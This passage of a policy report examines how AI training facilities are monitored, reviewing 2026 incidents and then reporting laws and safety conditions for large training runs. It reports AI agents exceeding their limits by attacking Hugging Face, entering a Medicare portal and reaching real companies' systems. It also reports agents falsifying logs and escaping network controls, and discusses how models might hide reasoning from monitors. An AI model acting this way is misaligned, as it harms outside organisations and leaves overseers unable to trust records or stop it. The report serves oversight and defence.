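OpenAI thus had its first signs about eight weeks before it made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. More sensors might not have helped, because people and tools had already noticed a good deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message exchange or its significance. OpenAI could truthfully have told an authority that it monitored its workloads, so asking only that question would not have revealed the problem.

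OpenAI afterwards invited outside investigators. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on its premises and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported the results in 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

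The most important finding for anyone designing a monitoring system is that agents had deliberately falsified some log entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications were small tests and easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents also changed some other logs they could reach, though the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. Monitoring proposals usually address the risk that an operator will edit the records. Because the software under observation also tried to edit them here, the test requires storage that neither the operator nor the workload can rewrite.

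The investigation was a real outside check, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says this lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The first visit was planned to last two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. METR also admits it was conscious that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

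METR's review did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the planned repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company working with OpenAI's lawyers, helped to validate key findings, but its role was closer to that of a hired auditor than an inspector. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing, while METR's own account praises OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions. Both accounts are consistent with the same weakness, that the outside reviewers had no right of access.

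#### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice it. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

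Anthropic ran the test environment with an outside company, Irregular, and the two had misunderstood each other about internet access. According to the prompt, the models had no access, but they did. Both companies could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. The eight questions have to cover contractors as well, because an authority that examined only Anthropic's own systems could have missed the faulty environment.

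A small random sample of transcripts would also probably miss something that occurred in only six of 141,006 runs. An inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Only automated search can cover that much text, but METR found that the AI agents it used to analyse OpenAI's transcripts were often unreliable. A sensible authority would search everything with software, then have people read the suspicious cases and a small random sample of the rest.

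#### The Medicare portal and the September training run

The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for information about public spending on medicines. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that it opened some private files, although the Australian authorities say that it did not reach individuals' personal data. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to tell the Australian government. The first delay was a failure of detection. An authority should record both delays, because a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would cover only the second.

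Detection was much faster on 20 September. A monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after an agent reached a chatbot outside its training environment, and a reviewer began work three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

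The 15 minutes may make the monitoring look better than it was. Mediafax says that OpenAI later found similar cases and that its system had underrated the severity of some. When an agent failed to get the answer it was looking for, reviewers sometimes assumed that it had also failed to get out. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI then paused work with its most capable models.

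#### What the disclosures leave out

These incidents are public mainly because two companies described them, so they are a poor guide to which companies are worst. A laboratory with no reported incidents may have excellent controls or may never have searched its transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outsiders to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

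Voluntary disclosure can also be slow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used the wiki as a message board. An authority that ranked laboratories by their number of published incidents would reward them for such delays.

### Model failures and monitoring failures

A facility is poorly monitored if its operator can't contain an agent, notice what it is doing or stop it. An agent going beyond its task is a separate fault, in the agent's behaviour. Either fault can occur without the other, and they need different fixes.

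The Hugging Face incident involved both. The agents attacked a company unrelated to their assigned tasks, and OpenAI did not act on its early warnings. On 20 September, monitoring detected the agent's misbehaviour, but the means of stopping the run failed. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that its training process had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The penalty might have improved a later version's behaviour, but it could not halt the run in progress.

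Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had good reason to think that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. This argument is persuasive for much of what happened, but weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, which recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

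A facility regulator should be concerned mostly with the monitoring fault. Better-behaved models would have prevented some of these incidents, but they would not reveal an unknown tenant or stop a human user who wanted to train something dangerous. The published accounts describe no undeclared buildings or missing chips, so an inspector who checked only ownership, inventory and tenants could have passed both companies the day before each incident.

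### Three invented facilities

The following sites are fictional. A leading American AI developer owns Redfield and is its only user. The site's logs are stored on the cluster itself, no outsider may read them, and nobody has ever tested its automatic stop. Outside testers escaped from one of its isolated environments last spring, and nobody has repeated the test since.

Stonefort is a foreign defence ministry's cluster at a classified address. Under an agreement with the authority, cleared inspectors count its chips, choose which records to read, and watch security tests and shutdown drills. They hear about incidents only during their quarterly visits.

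Mill Lane is a small American cloud provider that rents all its chips to two resellers. It keeps billing records but no workload logs, has never let outsiders test its security, and has no arrangement for reporting incidents. But it can cut off a customer within minutes, and its auditor watched it do so when one of the resellers failed to pay.

| | Redfield | Stonefort | Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
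| H100-equivalents | 300,000 | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| Ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inventory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenants | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| Records | Missing | Yes | Missing |
| Outside checks | Missing | Yes | Missing |
| Security | Missing | Yes | Missing |
| Incidents | Yes | Missing | Missing |
| Stopping | Missing | Yes | Yes |
| Missing answers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rank by capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
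| Rank by missing answers | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Redfield and Mill Lane are poorly monitored under the definition. Stonefort, the only site that is both foreign and secret, is not poorly monitored, although its incident reports should come sooner.

The two rankings put different facilities first. At 40% utilisation, Redfield could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 25 times as much as Mill Lane, so the authority should probably send its technical staff there first. Starting on Mill Lane takes less work, because the authority could post a legal demand to the two resellers for their customers' names the same afternoon.

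The authority shouldn't leave that letter for long, though. Mill Lane's 12,000 chips could perform about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough to exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold on their own. As long as the site's tenants are unknown, the authority can't tell whether those chips are being used separately or as part of a much larger training run.

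## What operators and developers should have to report

An authority can demand the names of Mill Lane's customers only if a law gives it that power, and as of December 2026 no general US law does. Most existing rules require AI developers to describe their models and safety practices. The one US rule that pushes data centers to identify their customers applies only abroad.

### The US rules of 2023 and 2024

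President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to a national reporting system because it covered both clusters and training runs. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster above the order's threshold had to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. A company training, or planning to train, a model above the order's threshold for models had to report its training activities, protections against theft and sabotage, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report.

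The order did not require cluster owners to list their tenants. A cloud company could have complied in full without naming a customer.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would notify BIS of any training run or cluster above the order's computing thresholds that it had or planned within six months. BIS would then send a questionnaire, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each, which is two months' work for one person.

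A separate Commerce proposal from January 2024 would have created a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them, and keep records of payment methods and internet addresses. If a foreign customer's order could produce a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. By including resellers, the proposal addressed the intermediaries that can hide the real user.

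Commerce had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the quarterly reports, but the cloud proposal kept some of its legal basis because it also drew on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

### Laws on developers and models

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters because a developer planning a run that size usually knows the total before it starts. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models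 and imposing fines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

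SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not meet either definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar thresholds but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires the largest developers to file ownership details with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. How much those audits reveal about data centers will depend on whether auditors must visit the sites or only compare a developer's conduct with its published promises.

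The original version of California's SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations certify developers who volunteered, so it would not have given the state a list of clusters. OpenAI backed four California bills, including measures on independent evaluation and auditor standards, and Governor Newsom signed two of the four, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

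Congress could replace much of this. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with frontier safety laws, while Congress was still considering its own bills. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk but leave other state AI laws in place.

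### Customer checks at data centers abroad

A BIS rule that applies directly to data centers took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop foreign companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

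The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together if they share workloads, and that access through an intermediary also counts. A site can also come under the rule after its chips arrive if it takes on a customer who puts it over the limit. Data centers that already provided such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

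The rule works as a know-your-customer rule because suppliers cannot plead ignorance. They have to ask whether a data center's customers are Chinese, and if the data center will not or cannot answer, they must resolve the matter before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A host that knows only the name of the leasing firm in its building may therefore struggle to buy more chips.

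ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI computing capacity by renting abroad, and a third of the capacity suited to training frontier models. It says Commerce is unlikely to enforce the rule firmly. It also raises concerns about an exemption for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show a user next. One data center company in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a firm with a leading short-video platform. That firm could genuinely need computing for recommendations, but the same chips could also train a language model.

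The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That support might lead a court to question whether BIS already had the authority to issue the rule.

Malaysia is planning its own law requiring data centers to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many AI chips they hold, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This would be close to a facility register, but The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that it would cover only chips under US export controls. An operator with a hall full of Huawei processors would not have to declare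 them. Parliament is due to receive the bill in 2027. In late November, the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China.

### Who has to file what

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | What they file | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission; serious incidents | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
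| California SB 53 | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model above 10^26 operations | Safety framework, model reports, internal-risk summaries, incidents | Model report at release; summaries usually every three months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model above 10^26 operations | Safety framework, ownership details, incidents | Incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
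| US remote-access rule | Chip suppliers and foreign data centers | Chinese and similar customers using over about 760 H100s | Licence applications with details of the end use | Before supply; existing services by mid-February 2027 | About $370,000 or twice the transaction's value; prison in criminal cases |

The penalties in the last row are Mondaq's figures for export violations in general. The remote-access rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A supplier doesn't need the licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the supplier reports the shipment to BIS each month, including the product, quantity and end user. Those reports could form part of a chip register for these five countries.

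### What these rules miss

The state laws and the EU AI Act impose duties on developers. The American developer that owns Redfield would have to publish a safety framework but wouldn't have to report how many chips the site holds. Mill Lane would report nothing under these laws because it rents out chips and trains no models. The remote-access rule doesn't cover Mill Lane either, because that rule applies to sites outside the United States. If Mill Lane were in Malaysia, its suppliers would already be asking who its resellers' customers were.

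The EU comes a little closer. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model. Separate energy-efficiency rules require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report energy use and other measurements every year. That is enough power for about 360 H100s, well below the "register" tier of the illustrative scheme. The reports don't cover AI chips or tenants, and sites used exclusively for defence are exempt. Still, a European authority that wanted a register could extend the existing form.

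There is a reasonable case for aiming reporting rules at developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law would apply to a company wherever it rents chips. But a regulator has to know which companies are large developers, and a secretive one will not identify itself. The regulator might first learn of it from an operator's report that a customer is renting 20,000 chips. Operators and developers should therefore both have to report, so that the regulator can use each one's reports to find gaps in the other's.

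### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

A report on one large training run doesn't cover the thousands of smaller experiments around it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide all their computing. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and the disclosures would let outsiders check whether a company had done so. Regulators could use the same information even if they didn't plan to slow development.

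The company would first log every workload in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Each entry would record the user, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research would also point to the code and data, and to any jobs or agents the work started. Entries for customer use would include the conversation unless the customer had a no-retention agreement.

Next, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify the workloads with a mixture of AI and human judgement. Any work that improves capabilities would count as "capabilities" compute, even if it also improves safety. The company would estimate idle chips separately. Dean and Larsen give a made-up example:

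| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Customer use that also feeds back into training | 2% |
| Other customer use | 19% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company would publish a breakdown like this perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that an outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 randomly selected projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be selected. The auditor would verify the disclosure.

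The project descriptions are a good, low-effort check on whether companies label their compute correctly. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work is really capabilities work, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45% for one report, but a company that kept mislabelling compute would face a new sample every fortnight. Splitting a project into small pieces wouldn't help, because the draw depends on total compute. However, someone still has to recognise from a description that the label is wrong.

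Counting the hours also requires deciding which activities to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method for making that decision and only two open sets of guidelines for such accounts. Two honest companies could therefore publish different figures for the same work.

#### The 6% error

Dean and Larsen claim that auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate based on argument, not a trial result, and it assumes auditing measures beyond the basic procedure above, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown.

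It also depends on the auditor knowing about all of the company's compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) separates the auditor's work into two tasks, confirming how the company uses the compute the auditor can see and ruling out hidden compute. Logs help mainly with the first task. Dean and Larsen are themselves among those most worried about outside compute and false classification, partly because both can distort the figures without anyone explicitly lying.

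Even a 6% error could be large in absolute terms. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could have 60,000 of them doing something other than what it reported. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough to train a model above California's threshold. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities work at 15% of compute, though they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. With an error of six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. The disclosure would still reveal a company using 66%, so it seems good enough to show a large shift in priorities but too coarse to rule out one forbidden run.

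A site regulator would also need to know which building the work ran in, which a company-wide percentage doesn't show. Companies could provide this by recording the site in each log entry.

### Transparency about automated research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, emphasizes what developers are learning more than how they divide their chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want more public information about the science of AI progress, how well AI can do AI research, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and the principles its models learn to follow.

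They would leave much of this voluntary. They recommend legal duties for risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave, but not for the underlying science, because they think mandatory disclosure should concentrate on risk. An authority would learn from the mandatory disclosures how a developer handles a dangerous model, but not where the developer's chips are.

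Two bills would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. A model can do a lot of work inside a data center before any customer sees it, so a rule that starts at public release would come too late to cover that work.

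ARI proposes that developers file confidential reports on research automation every quarter and whenever something material changes, and that the government publish aggregate information from them annually. An authority probably needs both public and confidential reports, because outside researchers can find mistakes in public reports that an official might miss, and confidential reports can contain details that no company would publish.

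At least one developer supports advance notice of training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that US law require companies to assess risks before each new training run and to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An authority that received a risk assessment before the run could still ask for changes.

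### A model filing for a 50,000-chip cluster

Harrow Point is an invented American data center with 50,000 H100s, which puts it in the "report" tier of the illustrative scheme. Its operator rents 35,000 chips to an AI developer called Tarn and 10,000 to a reseller called Oakline, and keeps 5,000 for its own work and spares. The filings below combine features of the rules and proposals above but do not come from any actual law.

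| Filing | Who files it, and when | What Harrow Point's filing contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Operator, 60 days before start-up and within 14 days of a change | Address, owners, 50,000 serial numbers, maximum power of 95 MW, every tenant with over 1,000 chips | Public: owner, county and size band; authority: everything |
| Large run | Developer, 30 days before any run expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP | Run T-7: 35,000 chips for 90 days, about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP; risk assessment; who can stop it | Authority, with a public summary when the model is released |
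| Use | Operator, monthly | Chip-hours for each tenant and declared purpose | Authority, with yearly totals for the public |
| Incident | Operator or developer, within 72 hours of detection | Dates of the event and its detection, systems affected, whether the run stopped | Authority and anyone affected; public summary after repairs |

Oakline would have to name any customer with more than 1,000 of its chips. If that customer was another reseller, the duty would pass down the chain until it reached the company that runs the workload.

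The run number, T-7, lets the authority connect reports from different buildings. If Tarn spread the run over three cloud providers, all three would include it in their monthly reports, so the authority could add up the chips. Tarn would also have to update its notice if the expected total rose by more than a fifth.

The use report for a 30-day month might look like this:

| User | Declared purpose | Chips | Chip-hours |
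|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | Training run T-7 | 35,000 | 25.2 million |
| Oakline's customers | Inference, with large users listed | 10,000 | 7.2 million |
| Operator | Own software and testing | 3,000 | 2.16 million |
| None | Spares and repairs | 2,000 | 1.44 million |
| Total | | 50,000 | 36 million |

The total has to equal 50,000 chips multiplied by 720 hours, so the operator can't leave out a group of chips. The operator knows from its bookings how many chips each tenant had, and doesn't need to see what they computed. The tenants report what they used the chips for. A tenant could still describe training as inference, and the authority would need technical checks to detect this.

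Suppose that on day 40 an agent in Tarn's run gets past the network controls and reaches an outside website. Tarn detects the breach two days later and stops the run within an hour. Its report is due on day 45 and has to give the dates of the breach and its detection, so the authority can see how long detection took.

### Cost

At the 2025 price used earlier, Harrow Point's chips would cost about $1.6 billion. If reporting took five full-time people at $200,000 each, the operator would spend $1 million a year, or about 0.06% of that sum. Ten times as much would be about 0.6%. BIS's 2024 estimate of two months' work per company was far lower, but it covered only notices and questionnaires, which would cost less than detailed logs and outside audits.

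Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a much stricter plan, with inspections and software that could halt chips remotely, and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few percent. The blog compares this to US controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections but don't make the drugs very expensive. Little evidence supports the guess, but it is a useful answer to people who consider any register an unbearable burden. Reporting alone should cost less than this plan.

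This argument is weakest for small providers, because the same $1 million a year would be about 3% of the price of a 1,000-chip cluster. The "register" tier should therefore require little more than one short form a year, plus incident reports.

### Confidentiality

A competitor could learn from Harrow Point's filings when Tarn expects to finish its next model, and a thief or foreign military could use a list of chip locations. The model filing therefore keeps exact addresses and current runs confidential. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly disclosure would be more revealing, since a sudden rise in the capabilities share could signal a coming release. Delaying publication by three months would protect some of that information but make the disclosure less useful for enforcing a cap.

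Contracts can also hinder reporting. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators. A reporting law should override such agreements for filings to the authority and require tenants to give the operator the information it needs to file.

The problem is harder between rival states. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It argues that each step that gives one side more assurance may also expose something valuable about the other. A notice like Tarn's, with the number of chips and the finishing date, would be routine for a domestic regulator, but a rival could use it as intelligence. States might agree to exchange only the site and a broad size range.

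### False reports

An operator can mislead an authority by lying or by choosing what to emphasise. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined over 7,800 filings about AI that companies had made to the US securities regulator, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. An open request such as "describe your safety practices" leaves more room for this kind of answer than a specific question such as "On what date did you last test the emergency stop, and how long did it take?"

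Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose figures through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would begin with the framework SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully before publishing them.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million looks weak for this purpose. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), Tarn pays about $1.7 million a day for its 35,000 chips, so the fine equals about 14 hours of rent. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales, and a board would find that harder to ignore.

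Large fines can also discourage honest reports. If an authority fined Tarn for the escape on day 40, Tarn's staff would have a reason to look less closely next time, and a developer with poor detection would pay nothing. The fine should be for a late, missing or false report rather than for the incident itself.

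## Safety conditions for large training runs

An authority can learn from a filing that Tarn is planning run T-7, but the filing doesn't make Tarn conduct the run safely. That requires guardrails, which are conditions that somebody can check and that have a consequence if the developer fails to meet them. "Tarn will take containment seriously" isn't a guardrail, because nobody can check it and it sets no consequence for failure. A usable guardrail would be that Tarn must be able to cut off all model output within one minute, and that the run can't start until an inspector has watched a successful drill.

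The table lists safety conditions for a run like T-7, from planning to release. If Tarn fails a condition, it has to delay the run, pause it, or keep the model out of wider use. The list draws on company practice and published proposals, and no US federal law requires any of these steps as a condition of training.

| Stage | Condition | What an inspector would ask for | Sign that it is only a formality |
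|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Notice or permission | A filing that predates the run and gives its planned size | Text copied from the previous run |
| Before | Safety case | Claims linked to test results, and any staff objections | No test result could have changed the conclusion |
| Before | Security of the weights | Outside testers' attempt to steal a dummy file | A general security certificate |
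| Before | Plan for stopping | A timed drill on the real cluster | A procedure that nobody has tried |
| During | Capability tests at set points | Saved copies of the model, to repeat the tests | Tests that slip until the run is over |
| During | Restricted network access | A live attempt to get out | A prompt telling the model it has no access |
| During | Monitoring of agents | Alerts triggered by planted test cases | Alerts that staff close without a reason |
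| During | Incident triggers | A list of events that force a pause, and past response times | The manager with the deadline decides |
| After | Review before internal use | A decision dated before staff got access | A review that considers only customers |
| After | Review before release | Examples of models held back or changed | Every model passes on schedule |

### Before the run

#### The safety case

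Safety-critical industries have for some time used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Writing a safety case for a training run is difficult because the model doesn't exist yet, so much of the argument has to be about the systems around it.

Tarn's main claim might be that no agent in T-7 will harm anyone outside the cluster. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent gets out during the run, monitoring misses 10% of escapes, and the emergency stop fails 5% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of an escape that nobody stops is:

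0.05 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.7%

But an agent capable of escaping may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If monitoring misses half of escapes, the chance rises to 2.6%. These numbers are invented, but inspectors should look hard for this dependence, particularly since OpenAI's agents tampered with log entries in the summer.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

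Under OpenAI's guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check training data both by hand and with AI agents, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can rewrite them. Testers should try to break the containment using partly trained versions of the model itself. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the initial training phase or later use of the model.

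The paper also asks staff to make the case in advance for how the run could go wrong, and it requires approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and ordinary technical staff, because three senior managers may overlook the same problems. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if it failed. That seems right, since a failed attempt warns the developer with little harm done. He worries more broadly that a list of risks, however long, covers only those that somebody thought of.

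Nobody may yet be able to make adequate safety cases for some models. In a 2024 discussion of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that the cleanest argument for the safety of the models of the time was that they lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, and that it was not yet obvious how to rule out certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. An authority that demands a complete safety case for such a model will either block the run or accept a weak case.

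An authority can at least check whether a developer uses its safety cases. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI approves these itself, but an inspector could pick 60 jobs at random and ask for the documents. If 5% of jobs had no valid safety case, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

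#### Protecting the weights and planning the stop

A limit on outgoing data is an easily measured security condition. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it out in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days if the cluster's only outgoing link carried 10 megabits per second. The limit doesn't stop a thief who walks out with a disk or compresses the file heavily, so it can't replace physical security and access controls.

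OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November, is an example of a stopping plan in practice. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks that number with a central service and rejects the request if somebody has cancelled the job. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers keep changing. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that this last rule already covered frontier research in November and was due to cover other work within days.

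OpenAI says that a job cannot produce output more than 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to stop it. This limit does not include the time it takes to notice a breach. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of the job's software may keep running, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. Any program that an agent had already planted on an outside server would presumably keep running too.

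### During the run

A developer should test the model's dangerous capabilities at points fixed in advance. The UK government recommends setting risk thresholds beforehand, committing to specific protections at each one, and being ready to pause if those protections are not in place. With four evenly spaced tests, T-7 would run for 22 or 23 days between tests and perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in each interval, nearly three times the EU's threshold for an entire model. The developer could also run a short test every day and carry out a full evaluation whenever the score jumped.

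Test results mean less if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers measure how often this happens and set a limit above which development cannot continue. They also advise against letting automated graders see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from the monitors.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that frontier training should have no live internet connection, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the barriers that block internet access. An inspector could ask for the latest results and then try an attack that the company had not prepared for.

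Monitoring is expensive but affordable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to AI systems that examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If generating attempts at tasks took 60% of T-7's compute, monitoring would add 12% to the run's compute, equivalent to 4,200 chips, or about $200,000 a day at the rental price assumed earlier.

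According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew which attack they had to catch. Planted cases that the monitoring team has never seen would be a better test.

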